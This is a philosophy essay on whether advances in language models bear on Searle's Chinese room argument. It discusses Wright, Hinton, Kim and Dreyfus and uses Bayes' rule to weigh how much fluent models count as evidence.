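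Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, so they take the finding as evidence of some of the ingredients of consciousness. They expect critics to argue that Claude has a workspace but obviously isn't conscious, so the theory must be false. More detailed measurements of the J-space wouldn't settle this, since both sides could agree on exactly how it works and still disagree about whether a workspace is enough for consciousness.

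## How AI progress has been read as evidence about the Chinese room

It is hard to say what progress in AI shows about Searle's Chinese room argument, because two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it understands. In 1980, Schank's programs could answer a few questions about restaurants. In a 2026 experiment, capable language models estimated patients' risk of kidney disease, and their screening decisions and bets mostly fitted those estimates. In another experiment, published in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down the steps. Some people think results like these refute Searle, while others think they change nothing, because he granted from the start that a program might answer perfectly.

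AI progress has removed one objection to Searle's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment in 2001 because a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was still science fiction, and he asked what anyone could learn from such a fanciful idea. Such a program no longer looks fanciful, which if anything helps Searle.

### Words as points on a map

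The journalist Robert Wright declares the Chinese room argument dead in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*. Searle had said that computers have syntax but no semantics. Wright replies that a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, or vector, that places it near words with similar meanings. He illustrates this by scoring animals for how deadly and how fast they are. A rattlesnake gets (8, 3), a scorpion (5, 2) and a tiger (10, 10), so the rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. Wright thinks a word's vector serves much the same function as a person's knowledge of what a tiger is, and that neither the man in the room nor his manuals contain anything like it.

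Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, draws a similar contrast in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He says that one can tell only whether two symbols are the same, whereas vectors capture how similar things are. Vectors therefore do differ from the characters that the man in the Chinese room matches by shape. This difference also strengthens McCarthy's point that one can't interpret the symbols in just any way.

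But "deadly" and "fast" are Wright's labels for the numbers. A man who receives (8, 3) and (5, 2) can calculate that they are 3.2 apart without knowing that they stand for animals. Searle's rule book could be any program, including one that does this calculation. Wright's conclusion therefore also requires the claim that the right relations among internal states are enough for meaning. William Rapaport defended a claim of this kind, which he called "syntactic semantics", long before there were language models. Although language models show that a system organised by such relations can hold a conversation, anyone who already rejected the claim can still reject it.

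Wright expects Searle to ask what connects the word "apple" to apples, and answers that models with cameras can recognise them. This is the robot reply again, and Searle can still answer that the camera only gives the man in the room more digits to process.

Wright defines understanding as the use of information-processing structures comparable to those that matter for understanding in the brain, and he leaves consciousness out. On this definition, researchers can find out how far a model understands by examining it. But Searle's defenders don't have to accept the definition, and Wright concedes that computers might lack understanding even if the Chinese room argument has failed.

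### Prediction that forces understanding

The blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) quotes Hinton's argument from performance, which is that no machine could become very good at predicting how a text continues without understanding it. As an example of why, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora told Quanta Magazine that someone who misses the irony in a passage will expect the wrong words to follow.

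Hinton adds that understanding is "the only way" to predict well, which is a claim about every possible system. Block's table of conversations would be a counterexample, but nobody could build it, so Hinton can limit his claim to machines that could exist. The network that learned shortest routes through Manhattan is harder for him to explain, because it gave almost perfect directions without a coherent map. Hinton could answer that it didn't really predict well, since it got lost after a few detours. That seems fair, but it means that a high score on ordinary cases doesn't show that a system predicts well in the way his argument requires.

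The blog post objects that its writer, too, spends a lot of time in research meetings doing "glorified autocomplete". People can make useful remarks without thinking much, but perhaps only because they understood the subject earlier, so this isn't a clear case of good prediction without understanding.

In a June 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton accused critics of raising the standard for understanding. When he was a student there in the 1970s, AI researchers took a simulated robot's ability to follow instructions about blocks as proof that it understood them. He complained that critics now dismiss what neural networks do as statistical correlation, "as if statistical correlations aren't understanding".

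Hinton's argument is a good reply to anyone who thought Winograd's SHRDLU understood its blocks but denies that a language model understands anything. It doesn't answer Searle, who thought SHRDLU understood nothing either. Hinton judges whether a system understands by what it can do. Searle was asking about whatever he has when he reads English and lacks when he processes Chinese, even if his answers are equally good in both.

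In 2002 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt agreed with Searle that passing a conversation test doesn't guarantee understanding. But they also claimed that a programmed computer could satisfy the ordinary criteria for understanding, and that one could check this by examining how it connects words with things. Language models are much better evidence for the second claim than for the first.

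### A rule book that nobody wrote

Since Searle's death in 2025, several philosophers writing about language models have asked narrower questions than his, such as what the models represent and which entity in a conversation would have beliefs. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), returns to the Chinese room and asks why people found it convincing.

Kim thinks the Chinese room, unlike some thought experiments, loses its force when the technology changes, because that force comes from the picture of a man turning pages. The picture suggests that an author fixed the rules in advance, that the symbols have no connections beyond those in the rules, and that the system has no access to its own processing. The trolley problem, by contrast, poses the same dilemma whether a runaway trolley or a self-driving car will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one.

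Learned networks don't fit this picture well. Kim cites a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The network learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle and combine them, a method that nobody had programmed or included in the training data. Kim also cites the experiments in which models sometimes detected a planted concept, as evidence that they have some access to their own states.

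This is a plausible account of why the room seems less convincing than it did, but it's weaker as an objection to the argument. A model's weights normally stay fixed throughout a conversation, like the pages of the book. It also makes no difference to Searle who wrote the rules. If training had produced the book, including its rotations, the man could follow it and still know no Chinese. Searle replaced the book with water pipes and then with a hall full of people, and reached the same verdict each time. Kim accepts that the formal argument may survive, and asks only that its defenders support it with something other than the old picture.

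Kim proposes replacing the question of whether a system understands with three questions: how well its states reflect the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has experiences. Kim rates the room high on experience, because the man is conscious, and near zero on the other two. Both ratings are doubtful. Defenders of the systems reply would deny that the man's experiences belong to the system, and a book that lets him answer any question as well as a native speaker would surely have to reflect much of the world's structure.

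The philosopher Emma Borg also separated the question of meaning from the question of understanding, which Searle ran together. According to Kim, Borg argued in 2025 that the outputs of language models are meaningful because the models defer to people's existing use of words. But she thought it might make no sense to say that the models understand. If she is right, Searle could be right about understanding even though he was wrong about meaning.

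### A language model worked out by hand

A defender of Searle can answer Wright, Hinton and Kim in the same way. A trained network is still a program, and the man in the room could do its arithmetic by hand. Llama-3 70B has about 70 billion weights, and producing one word, or part of a word, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man would need about 4,400 years to do this.

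He clearly wouldn't learn any Chinese this way, and he might not even see a Chinese character, only numbers. It is harder to say whether anything else in the process understands, and on that question the new version seems less persuasive than the old one. In the original story, the man appears to do the whole job himself, so his ignorance feels decisive. In the new version he is more like a single nerve cell, which nobody expects to understand the words it helps produce.

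The extreme slowness also makes it hard to trust one's reaction. Pinker suggested in 1997 that Searle had slowed thinking down until people no longer recognised it as understanding, much as they can't see electromagnetic waves whose frequency is too low. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had already argued in 1989 that slowness doesn't rule out thought.

Long before language models existed, critics questioned whether such intuitions were evidence. Block wrote in 1980 that science can overrule these intuitions, and that people might have to revise their concept of understanding if some robots turned out to be the same natural kind of thing as themselves. Cole produced the opposite intuition by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious and wrongly found it implausible that they could collectively understand English.

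Pinker thinks Searle was only exploring how people use the word "understand". Intuition is decent evidence about that, and competent English speakers agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. But intuition is poor evidence about what billions of interacting parts can produce. Searle could reply that his case rests not on intuition but on the premise that syntax isn't enough for semantics, though the room was his main support for that premise.

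### What Dreyfus predicted

Hubert Dreyfus predicted that programs made of explicit rules would fail at everyday tasks because they would lack common sense. He argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday skill depends on a background that people have never put into words and that nobody could write out as rules for manipulating symbols.

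Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write down the rules for everyday situations such as eating in a restaurant, and nobody has. Schank's scripts would have proved him wrong if they had grown to cover ordinary life, but they didn't, and the systems that now converse about ordinary life learned from examples. A trained network also follows explicit rules, but these are rules for arithmetic, so they don't count against Dreyfus.

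In 1988 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus suggested that a network might need a humanlike body and human needs before it would generalise as people do. Language models count against this suggestion, because they have neither and still respond sensibly to a vast range of new requests. But they learned from text written by people who have bodies, so the brothers may have been right that a sense of what is appropriate comes from having a human body and human needs.

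### What a fluent model does to the odds

Bayes' rule explains why a machine's success could count against Dreyfus but not against Searle. The updated odds on a claim are the prior odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader in 1980 is 60% confident in Searle's claim that running a program is never enough for understanding. She thinks the chance that engineers will build a fluent language model depends on computers and data, and she puts it at 30% whether or not Searle is right.

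| | Searle is right | Searle is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence beforehand | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a fluent model | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Her odds were 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5 to 1. After a fluent model appears, they are 0.18 to 0.12, which is still 1.5 to 1. The odds would also stay the same if she had put both chances at 1% or at 99%.

Another reader might agree with Hinton that fluency requires understanding. She would consider a fluent program very unlikely if Searle is right, say 3% instead of 30%. The first product is then 0.018, and her confidence in Searle falls from 60% to 13%. But this result depends on Hinton's claim, which Searle denied. A fluent model is evidence that his claim and Hinton's are not both true, and she has to decide which to give up.

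If a program of handwritten rules had mastered everyday life, that would have been stronger evidence against Dreyfus's claim than failure is for it. Suppose the program had a 2% chance of succeeding if he was right and a 30% chance if he was wrong. Success would have divided the odds that he was right by 15. Failure, which had a 98% chance if he was right and a 70% chance if he was wrong, multiplies those odds by only 1.4.

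A model's statements about itself are weak evidence for or against Searle's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT, asked in 2024 whether it understood English words, answered yes. It then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning. People have written plenty of text supporting both answers, so a model trained on that text could easily produce either, whether or not it understood anything.

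Findings about a network's internal workings can be strong evidence, but usually about claims other than Searle's. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together from statistical patterns without reference to meaning. *Does AI Understand the World* argues that Othello-GPT isn't one, because it built a model of the board. An encoding of the board that controls the network's moves is much more likely if the network keeps track of the game than if it only imitates sequences of moves. If the chances are 60% and 6%, finding the encoding multiplies by ten the odds that it keeps track of the game. But Searle allowed a program to have any internal structure, even that of a Chinese speaker's brain, so the encoding is no less likely if he is right than if he is wrong.

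The same findings can still affect how confident someone should be that a particular model understands. Suppose the first reader, who is 40% confident that the right program would be enough, thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain model runs such a program. If she also thinks that only its program could make the model understand, she should be 12% confident that it does (0.4 × 0.3). Discoveries about its representations might raise the 30% to 80%, and her confidence to 32%. They can't raise it above 40% unless they also make her less confident that Searle is right.

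Research on brains might provide evidence about Searle's position. He thought that understanding depends on biological powers of the brain, and he linked it to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if consciousness turns out to depend on how information flows through networks of neurons, this will favour functionalists, but if it depends on lower-level biology, this will favour Searle. Some work on anaesthesia suggests that people lose consciousness when the flow of information in the cortex breaks down, but the question remains open.
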